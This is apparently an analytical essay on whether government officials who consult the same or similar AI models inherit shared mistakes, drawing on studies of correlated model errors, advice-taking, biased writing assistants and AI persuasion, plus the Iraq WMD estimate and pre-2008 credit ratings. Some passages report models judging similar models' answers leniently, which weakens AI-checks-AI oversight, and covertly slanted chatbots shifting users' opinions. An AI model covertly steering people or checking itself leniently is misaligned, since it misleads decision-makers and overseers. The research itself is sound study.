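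After one warning, the minister should put the chance of invasion at 50%. If a second agency warns independently, the chance rises to 80%. But if both agencies took their judgement from the same model, it would have given them the same answer whether it was right or wrong, so the second warning adds nothing and the chance is still 50%. A minister who takes the agreement as confirmation will wrongly believe it is 80%.

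Real agencies would fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of cases in which both judgements simply come from the model, with the two agencies judging independently in the rest. The odds of invasion after two warnings are:

odds = (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × [0.8*c* + 0.8²(1 − *c*)] ÷ [0.2*c* + 0.2²(1 − *c*)]

If *c* is one half, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The second warning has raised the chance by 10 percentage points instead of 30, so even partial dependence removes most of the warning's value. Wrongly assuming independence causes a larger error when more agencies give warnings. A minister who hears three warnings and assumes they are independent will be 94% sure of an invasion, when the right figure could still be 50%.

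A minister who receives assessments from two agencies can't tell from the documents whether they were reached independently. Each has a different agency's name on it and may cite different sources, even if both agencies used the same AI model. To judge how much the second assessment adds, the minister would need to know which model each agency used and whether its analysts had reached a view before consulting it. Each agency could state both in one line at the front of its assessment.

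The agencies could also make agreement between their assessments stronger evidence. One of them could keep a small team that drafts without a model, although that takes people and time. Giving each agency a different vendor's model would be cheaper now that the Pentagon has agreements with several vendors, but it would restore independence only as far as the models make different mistakes.

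## Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

An official who has read Claude's summary of the two clinic evaluations can ask Gemini for another. How much the second summary adds depends on the models' error correlation, which measures the extent to which they are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means the errors are identical.

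### What a second or third adviser adds

Averaging several estimates helps because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose N advisers are equally accurate, none of them leans high or low overall, and every pair has the same error correlation r. The variance of an adviser's error is then its average square, and the variance for the average of their estimates is:

variance of the average = variance of one adviser × [1 + (N − 1)r] ÷ N

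With independent advisers, r is 0 and the variance falls to 1/N of what it was. The effective number of advisers is how many independent ones would do as well as the N correlated ones:

effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]

At an error correlation of 0.2, three advisers count as about 2.1 independent ones (3 ÷ 1.4). At 0.77, they count as about 1.2 (3 ÷ 2.54). Consulting more models then barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. A thousand models with an error correlation of 0.77 would count as 1.3 independent ones. The same limit applies to the ensemble that Hedden and Raghavan propose in reply to critics of shared algorithms.

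### A hundred officials and one model

Suppose a hundred officials each estimate how many patients a clinic will see next year. Their errors are independent and have a variance of 1, so the average of their estimates has an error variance of only 0.01. Then they all start consulting the same model and give its estimate half the weight. If the model's error is unrelated to theirs and has variance v, the new variances are:

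- each official: (0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × v)
- the average of all hundred: (0.25 × 0.01) + (0.25 × v)

If the model is as good as an official, v is 1. Consulting it then cuts each official's error variance from 1 to 0.5, so each is right to do so. But the variance of their average rises from 0.01 to about 0.25, which is 25 times worse. Averaging still cancels out the officials' own errors, but it can't remove the model's error, which is in all hundred estimates. The average improves only if 0.0025 + 0.25v is less than 0.01. This requires v to be below 0.03, which means the model's typical error must be less than about a sixth of an official's. A department could avoid the problem by collecting the hundred estimates before anyone consults the model, then counting the model's estimate once.

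Officials usually decide separately, though, and nobody averages the results. If an error of more than 1.5 in either direction leads to a bad decision, and errors follow a bell curve, about 13 of the hundred officials would decide badly on a typical question without the model. Some would guess too high and others too low. With the model, the average drops to about 3. On most questions hardly anyone decides badly, but on about one in 370 the model is off by 3 or more, and roughly half the officials or more make the same bad decision, which would almost never happen if they judged independently.

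This is a good trade if the total harm is just the sum of the harm at each clinic, but it could be a bad one if simultaneous mistakes do extra damage. When one regional health office underestimates winter demand, it can send patients to neighboring regions, but that doesn't work if half the regions have made the same mistake.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, a shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than each firm's own evaluator. Two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Each firm can use its own evaluator's ranking or the ranking from an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the runner-up on a list that may be wrong. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get the top choice from an independent ranking,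 unless the first firm had already hired that person.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than human evaluators but lowers the combined quality of the people hired when both firms use it. Each firm will still adopt it, because it does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either is better on average than the second choice. The second is that the firm that chooses second does better when its rival chooses less accurately. A nearly perfect algorithm wouldn't cause this problem, but one that is only somewhat better than people can.

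### What the large comparisons found

How much this matters depends on how strongly real models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. One had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and the other, HELM, had 71 models' answers to 14,042. Because good models agree when they are right, the paper measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

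Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared mistakes in an analysis by Kim and colleagues. On the HELM benchmark, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. When one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement rose by more than 5 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

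They also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. This is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because if every model had been perfect, all the firms would have chosen the same top quarter and left out 75%.

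Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for chance agreement. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, which can look like similarity. Their measure takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that could have been left over:

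similarity = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was. On this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. An official who asks one model to check another's draft may therefore get a lenient check, probably most lenient on the errors the two models share.

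Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), the least worrying of the large studies, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. They found real similarity between models, but people who were turned down by every model and had no recourse were rare. Changing the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions, so officials who word their questions differently get some variety even from one chatbot, though not necessarily better answers.

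### How much of this is just hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such results depend largely on the baseline. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. Their main point is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model gets 2% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, and a test has equal numbers of each. Two models whose errors are independent on each question will have an error correlation of about 0.3, because both make most of their errors on the hard half.

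When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline, the excess agreement on both leaderboards shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has learned the same false fact, their method counts the question as hard. They showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which looked unrelated to one another. The similarity appeared only as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. For HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to work. On the other leaderboard, they concluded that some shared behaviour was real, because the models clustered by developer.

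The reason two models fail on the same questions matters little to an official deciding whether to consult a second model, but more to a department deciding whether to keep its economist. If the questions are hard for everyone, the economist may well get them wrong too. If the models have learned the same mistake or lack the same fact, a person can often correct the answer. A regional manager, for example, can easily say whether a clinic closed in March.

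### Three models and 568 forecasts

The figure of 0.77 comes from Spiro, whose study is closer to government work because it is about predicting events. He took 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that were resolved between 2019 and 2025, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The outcomes may have been in some of the models' training data, so Spiro also dropped 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with great confidence, and the average correlation hardly changed.

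These models are old, and he prompted them to reply with a number and no reasoning. They also had no access to the news. Officials today use much stronger models that can usually search and reason before answering.

A more basic problem is that both errors subtract the same outcome, which raises the correlation however the models behave. Imagine two models that know nothing and have no connection with each other. Each picks probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions turn out to be yes. The outcome then has a variance of 0.25 and each model's guesses have a variance of 0.04, so the error correlation is:

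0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

That is higher than Spiro's figure for any pair of real models. His 0.77 is still the right number for the averaging formula, because averaging two uninformed guesses adds no information about the future. But it doesn't show that the models share peculiar mistakes, because independent human forecasters would also have highly correlated errors if their forecasts were this uninformative. Spiro compares his result with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but he took that range from earlier research on other questions. A fairer comparison would score people and models on the same questions, and compare their predictions separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no.

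There is better evidence that the models tend to err in the same direction. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points depending on the model.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards what the models would say. But the models were often right and the crowd was becoming more accurate as news came in, so some movement towards their answers would be expected anyway. After he adjusted for this, the remaining shift was 0.023 on a scale where 1 would mean adopting the models' answer completely. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the true effect could be zero or several times larger than the estimate.

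The test had about 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of the estimated size more than three times in four. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for a proper test, but by his own figures it would need about 1,300. The second forecast was also made little more than two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have relied on it much, so the result provides almost no evidence about officials in 2026.

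Spiro's last test compared biases by topic. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd had overestimated the chance of a yes on much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the resemblance disappeared. He concludes that the models learned people's existing biases from their writing, which would make a chatbot likely to confirm an official's mistake. This is plausible, but he had only five topics to compare, and the change over time could easily be due to chance.

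### Tests on newer models

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts directly, which avoided the problem of the shared outcome. The researchers gave the same research notes on 113 questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model they had trained for forecasting. GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi made very similar predictions, while Grok 4's differed. The researchers then looked for the best combination of five forecasts. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, so those two were close to interchangeable. However, the paper gave no margins of error, and two good forecasters will often agree because they are both right.

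The most direct evidence about models from 2026 suggests that they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two AI-written answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 judges with uncorrelated errors.

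An official could use that correlation, r, to estimate how likely a second model is to be wrong when the first is. If two models are each wrong a fraction e of the time on two-way choices, and one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is e + r(1 − e). With e at 8% and r at 0.56, that chance is about 60%, compared with 8% for independent models. In the clinics example, where one draft in ten contained a serious error, a second model with the same correlation would agree with the error in about six briefings out of a hundred, while the colleague who read the evaluations herself let through two.

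Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the models' errors were correlated because some questions were hard. They measured difficulty by how well weaker open-weight models did. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between frontier models almost unchanged in these 400 cases, and reduced it only from 0.42 to 0.38 in a second set of 300. This partly answers Jo and colleagues, although strong models may find different questions hard than weak models do. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. The evidence has clear limits, since each model made only about 30 errors in the 400 cases, and the task was judging chatbot answers rather than policy analysis.

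Other tests give a wide range of correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were no more alike than others. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared seven mostly older models on 555 multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Task | Error correlation | Three such models count as |
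|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* (2026) | Numerical estimates | About 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nee and colleagues | Multiple choice | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, weaker open-weight models | Choosing the better answer | 0.20 | 2.1 |

On the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of only 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Claude and Gemini were the two best models, which doesn't fit the earlier finding that better models are more alike. Grok also differed from other models in forecasting, but a later version shared many errors with GPT and Claude when judging answers. A department therefore can't look up how independent two vendors are. It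 would have to test their models on its own kind of question, and repeat the test when the models change.

Knowing that two models come from different companies is a poor substitute for testing whether they make the same mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one of Google's Gemma models and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same one. But taking a majority vote brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no combination beat the best single model.

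Voting can even give worse answers than the best model alone. In the test by Nee and colleagues, the most popular answer among the seven models was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the best model. But at least one model was right on 99.8% of the questions, so anyone who could tell which model to believe would have got nearly all of them right. An official who sees Claude and Gemini disagree about the clinics knows what to check, but still needs the evaluations or the economist to settle it.

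Many policy questions have no single right answer, so researchers have also measured how varied the models' suggestions are. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared open-ended answers from 23 models in 13 languages, using a similarity score on which identical texts get 1. Answers from the same model scored 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. Using several models instead of one therefore closed about half the gap in variety between a single model and a group of people.

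Asking AI models for something unusual makes their answers more varied, but they still match more often than people's do. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 models tasks such as naming a city, and rewarded them for choosing differently from an unseen partner. People matched 3.5% of the time, while models paired with a copy of themselves matched 27% of the time. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies, but more often than people. Two agencies that each ask for an option nobody else will have thought of could well get the same one.

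## Whether officials follow what the model says

A mistake that GPT, Claude and Gemini all make does no harm in government if officials reject it. It can still affect a decision in three ways. In the clinics case, the model might recommend ending the subsidy, and the official might agree. She might instead start without a firm view and gradually adopt the model's position as she drafts with its help. Or the model might leave the evaluation with poor results out of its summary, so she never considers it.

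Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. For recommendations, researchers can record someone's estimate before and after she sees the model's:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the official ignored the model, and 1 means she copied it. The example of a hundred officials and one model assumed 0.5, while Spiro's estimate for Metaculus forecasters was close to zero. To detect drift, researchers have to compare people who write with a slanted assistant to people who write alone, and ask both groups for their own opinions afterwards. The text isn't enough evidence, because the writers might have accepted suggestions only to save effort. Omissions are the hardest to study, because someone has to establish what the official would have found without the model.

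### Accepting a recommendation

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an official's working day. The participants were 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%. Those with chatbots that were right 53–73% of the time scored 57%, which was still better than the control group.

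These averages hide a large cost when the chatbot was wrong. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, and the share who answered correctly was:

| Questions | No chatbot | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Overall, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion gave about half as many correct answers as they would have without it. That is close to the earlier assumption that agencies adopt a shared model's mistake half the time.

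How accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm depends on how well people manage without it:

break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion ÷ (gain from a correct one + loss from a wrong one)

On the hard questions this is about 17%, so almost any chatbot would help. On the easy ones it is about 81%, although that figure rests on only four questions. The same model could therefore help an official who is new to clinic funding and mislead an economist who has worked on it for years.

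The caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, about a third still answered wrongly when the chatbot had given them the right answer. They said they followed the chatbot roughly 70% of the time, and they agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots at similar rates. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, so they seem not to have known when to follow it.

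The conditions were artificial. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and more than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check. An official who has both clinic evaluations and time to read them could do better.

People who have already given an answer often keep it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them.

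Judges override algorithms fairly often too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The tool must have changed fewer than 70% of their decisions, because judges would have made many of the same ones without it. In another study in the review, with only 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, apparently because they picked out what mattered in the rest of the case file, while others made worse ones. Overriding the model is useful only if the person has information the model lacks, as when a regional manager knows that a clinic has closed.

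In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials who use algorithmic decision tools. Most said they combined the tool's output with their own judgement, while some ignored it and few deferred to it. But officials can report only the influence they notice.

In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. They found no sign of automation bias, which would have led participants to stick with the algorithm's prediction more than with the expert's. A second experiment found "selective adherence", meaning that participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm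 or the expert. When the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, they found neither pattern. They thought a recent national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm might have made the civil servants more careful.

These results are reassuring about whether officials trust machines blindly, but less reassuring about the risk of many officials relying on the same advice. Officials might trust a model no more than they trust a colleague, but the model advises thousands of people instead of a few. Selective adherence would limit the damage in some cases, because advice that appeals to a prejudice influences only the people who hold that prejudice.

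### Changing views while writing

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on the now very old GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it up so that its suggestions favored one side. People who had the assistant argued for that side about twice as often as people who wrote alone.

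Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned towards the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 10% of participants whose opinion the assistant supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted.

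Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. That is a small change for one person, roughly from the 50th to the 58th percentile of opinion, but people who use the same assistant tend to shift the same way.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports similar results from 2,582 people. The topics were weightier and included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Slanted suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions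 shift societal attitudes*.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant spent less effort searching their memories for ideas and more on judging and extending the ideas on the screen. A regional manager who writes this way could fail to mention a clinic closure she knows about because nothing on the screen reminded her of it.

Researchers told the assistants in these experiments to take one side. An ordinary chatbot's slant is usually weaker, so it probably affects opinion less. But an official who asks a chatbot for a complete first draft lets it do far more of the writing than these participants did.

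### Persuasion in conversation

Officials also discuss problems with chatbots. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing leftover city money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then settled on a final one. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats moved an average of about 8% of the money from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved about as much money in the opposite direction.

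Developers can make models more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

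In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then matched newer models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters shifted these ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap closed when the AI was limited to replies about as short and slow as a person's, which suggests that its advantage lies mostly in how much information it can supply.

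The AI in these contests had instructions to persuade, which a government chatbot normally does not have. The participants were also members of the public, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among those who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). A specialist official would probably be harder to persuade than the average participant.

It is less clear how long such effects last. The contest with the debaters and the study by Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgement that persisted for at least two weeks, but in a sample of only about 50 people. Even if the effects fade, that protects decisions less than it protects opinions. If the agency head ends the clinic subsidy on Friday, it makes little difference what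 the official thinks of it next summer. The model's influence also has little time to wear off if the official uses it every day.

Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But how much a version of the AI changed people's attitudes was unrelated to how much it changed their behaviour. A department that surveyed its officials' opinions before and after introducing a chatbot could find no difference even if the chatbot had changed their decisions.

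### What the official never sees

Being sceptical of a model's opinions does little to help officials notice what its summaries leave out. If they open the original documents one time in five, they will miss an omitted evaluation the other four times.

Research on older kinds of automation gives some reason to worry that officials will rely too much on AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in settings such as aviation have acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag.

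A second task in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues comes closer to policy work. Participants used the model to learn about obscure subjects, such as a 1900 law on trade in wildlife. About 81% of them began by asking what the subject was, so the model supplied their first facts. Those who talked to a biased model often shifted their opinions towards its bias. In the budget conversations, the biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as security or fairness.

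Even the neutral model, which nobody had told to take sides, moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on subjects that liberals tend to favour. The researchers hadn't expected this.

But participants in this task got all their new information from the model, whereas officials also have the documents, their colleagues and their memory of the last review. The buried-result test suggested for Britain's tools would show how much those other sources protect officials from being misled by the model.

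### Warnings, disclosure and training

Governments mostly deal with this problem by telling staff to check the model's output. The experiments give little reason to think this is enough. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither prevented the shift in opinion.

Noticing a model's bias didn't clearly protect people from it. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people with a biased model recognised the bias, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were influenced less in a few of the comparisons. This is weak evidence that training would help, because these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

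Warnings can also put people off good advice. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues was right on 85% of their multiple-choice questions. If a chatbot were that accurate on the 35 questions in the table, caseworkers would get about 65% right (0.85 × 73% + 0.15 × 19%), compared with 38% alone. A warning that made them ignore the chatbot would eliminate that gain. Caseworkers lack a way to tell the wrong suggestions from the right ones.

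Gosciak and colleagues doubt that confidence scores will help where people and models make similar mistakes. They are more hopeful about exact quotations from the rules, which a caseworker can look up if she has time. But quotations wouldn't reveal an omission, since a summary could leave out the worst result even if every quotation in it were accurate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, and notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A department could start new users on old cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong. It could also ask officials to write down a view before they open the chatbot. They could still be swayed by a wrong answer, because the people judging faces had answered first and still switched to a biased AI's answer a third of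 the time. But the department would have a record of how often the model changed an official's mind.

Disclosing the use of AI in a briefing might matter more to the person who receives it than to the one who writes it. *Evaluating the efficacy and role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policy making*, a registered trial, asks policymakers and analysts in low- and middle-income countries to assess policy notes written by researchers or mainly by AI. It also tests whether telling them about the AI changes their opinion of the notes.

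### Decisions at the top of government

None of these experiments studied a real decision by a minister or agency head. Such people may be harder to influence than the participants, because they often have firm views, rival advisers and a reputation to protect. But they also cover more subjects, with less time for each, and usually see the model's text under an official's name.

A model's influence should weaken as its advice passes through other people. In an invented example, an official moves half of the way from her own estimate to the model's, and the agency head then moves 60% of the way towards the official's estimate. The model's weight in the agency head's view is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. But if the agency head then checks the briefing with the same model, probably as a precaution, and moves halfway towards its answer, the weight rises to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3), or 65%.

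Researchers have begun to work with officials on real policy evidence. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, another registered trial, gives Sri Lankan government officials a tool that searches and summarises policy documents and evaluation reports, with links to the sources. Trials like this can show whether officials use more evidence. To learn whether a shared model shifts decisions in the same direction, a government could give departments access in random order and compare their decisions on similar questions, such as whether to renew a grant, before and after each gets access. The study would have to start before every department had the chatbot, and it is largely too late for that in Washington and London.

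## Whether a shared model differs from shared briefings, newspapers and consultants

Officials relied on common sources long before they had chatbots, so it is reasonable to ask what is new about sharing a model. At least four older sources resemble a shared model in some way.

Each morning US intelligence agencies produce the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles for the president and some senior officials. On larger questions the agencies write a joint National Intelligence Estimate, which is supposed to be their most authoritative judgement.

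Wire services and leading newspapers reach far more officials, and they often carry the same material. For example, when the wire service UPI (2005) reported two critics' complaints about the Daily Brief, it took them from an interview the critics had given to the New York Times. An official who read both articles was therefore relying on the same interview.

Before 2008, banks, investors and regulators all used the same few credit rating agencies' grades of how likely borrowers were to repay. Large consultancies advise many departments and can sell much the same plan to more than one. Their reports are often confidential, so a mistake they repeat across departments is hard to document. By contrast, official inquiries documented the failures over Iraq and mortgage ratings in detail.

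### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorise war, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had biological weapons, was producing chemical weapons again and had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. "These assessments were all wrong," according to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of President George W. Bush's WMD Commission. Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile germ factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

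The agencies did disagree about some of the evidence. The CIA thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium, and said that without the tubes it wouldn't have concluded that the nuclear programme had restarted. The Energy Department, which had more nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for something else, but that the remaining evidence was enough to support the conclusion. Anyone who combined the Energy Department's view of the tubes with the CIA's view of the rest would have rejected the conclusion. The estimate's wording, "most agencies believe", hid this.

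The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. It also rejected a complaint that the estimate had deliberately left out an army intelligence centre's more cautious view of Iraq's chemical stockpile, on the grounds that the centre had passed up several chances to record a dissent. But CIA weapons analysts described managers who rewarded the consensus view and discouraged others. An Energy Department analyst said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the weapons analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views. The figure was 23% across the CIA's whole analytical branch, so the problem was not limited to Iraq.

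Few of those voting on the Iraq war studied the disagreements. In The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read the full estimate before the vote, while the offices of 38 said they hadn't or couldn't recall. The public version left out the Air Force's objection to a claim about Iraqi drones and turned several judgements into statements of fact by dropping phrases such as "we assess".

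The WMD Commission found that the Daily Brief sometimes credited information to several sources when nearly all of it came from one, and that daily repetition made the judgements seem more certain than they were. Answers to one official's follow-up questions also went out as further briefs, which could make a subject look more important to everyone else.

Even so, the shared documents weren't the only cause. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons, and the commission thought this was a reasonable starting assumption, given Saddam Hussein's record. Advisers can therefore make the same mistake without reading the same briefing, if they base their judgments on the same past events.

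### Credit ratings before 2008

A mortgage security pays investors out of many homeowners' repayments. Most buyers relied on a rating agency's grade instead of examining the underlying loans. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that, by some accounts, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issued about 98% of all credit ratings. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

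Many of these securities had the top grade, AAA. From July 2007, Moody's and S&P cut the vast majority of those AAA ratings to junk, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the mass downgrades made the securities' value plummet. Institutions on several continents lost money together. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) attributes 40% of the write-downs it tallies to North American banks, 33% to European banks, and 22% to insurers and asset managers.

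Busy people had used the ratings to decide what they could ignore. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Officials relied on the ratings too. According to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), admitted that many regulators, including her own agency, had wrongly assumed that AAA securities would remain easy to sell.

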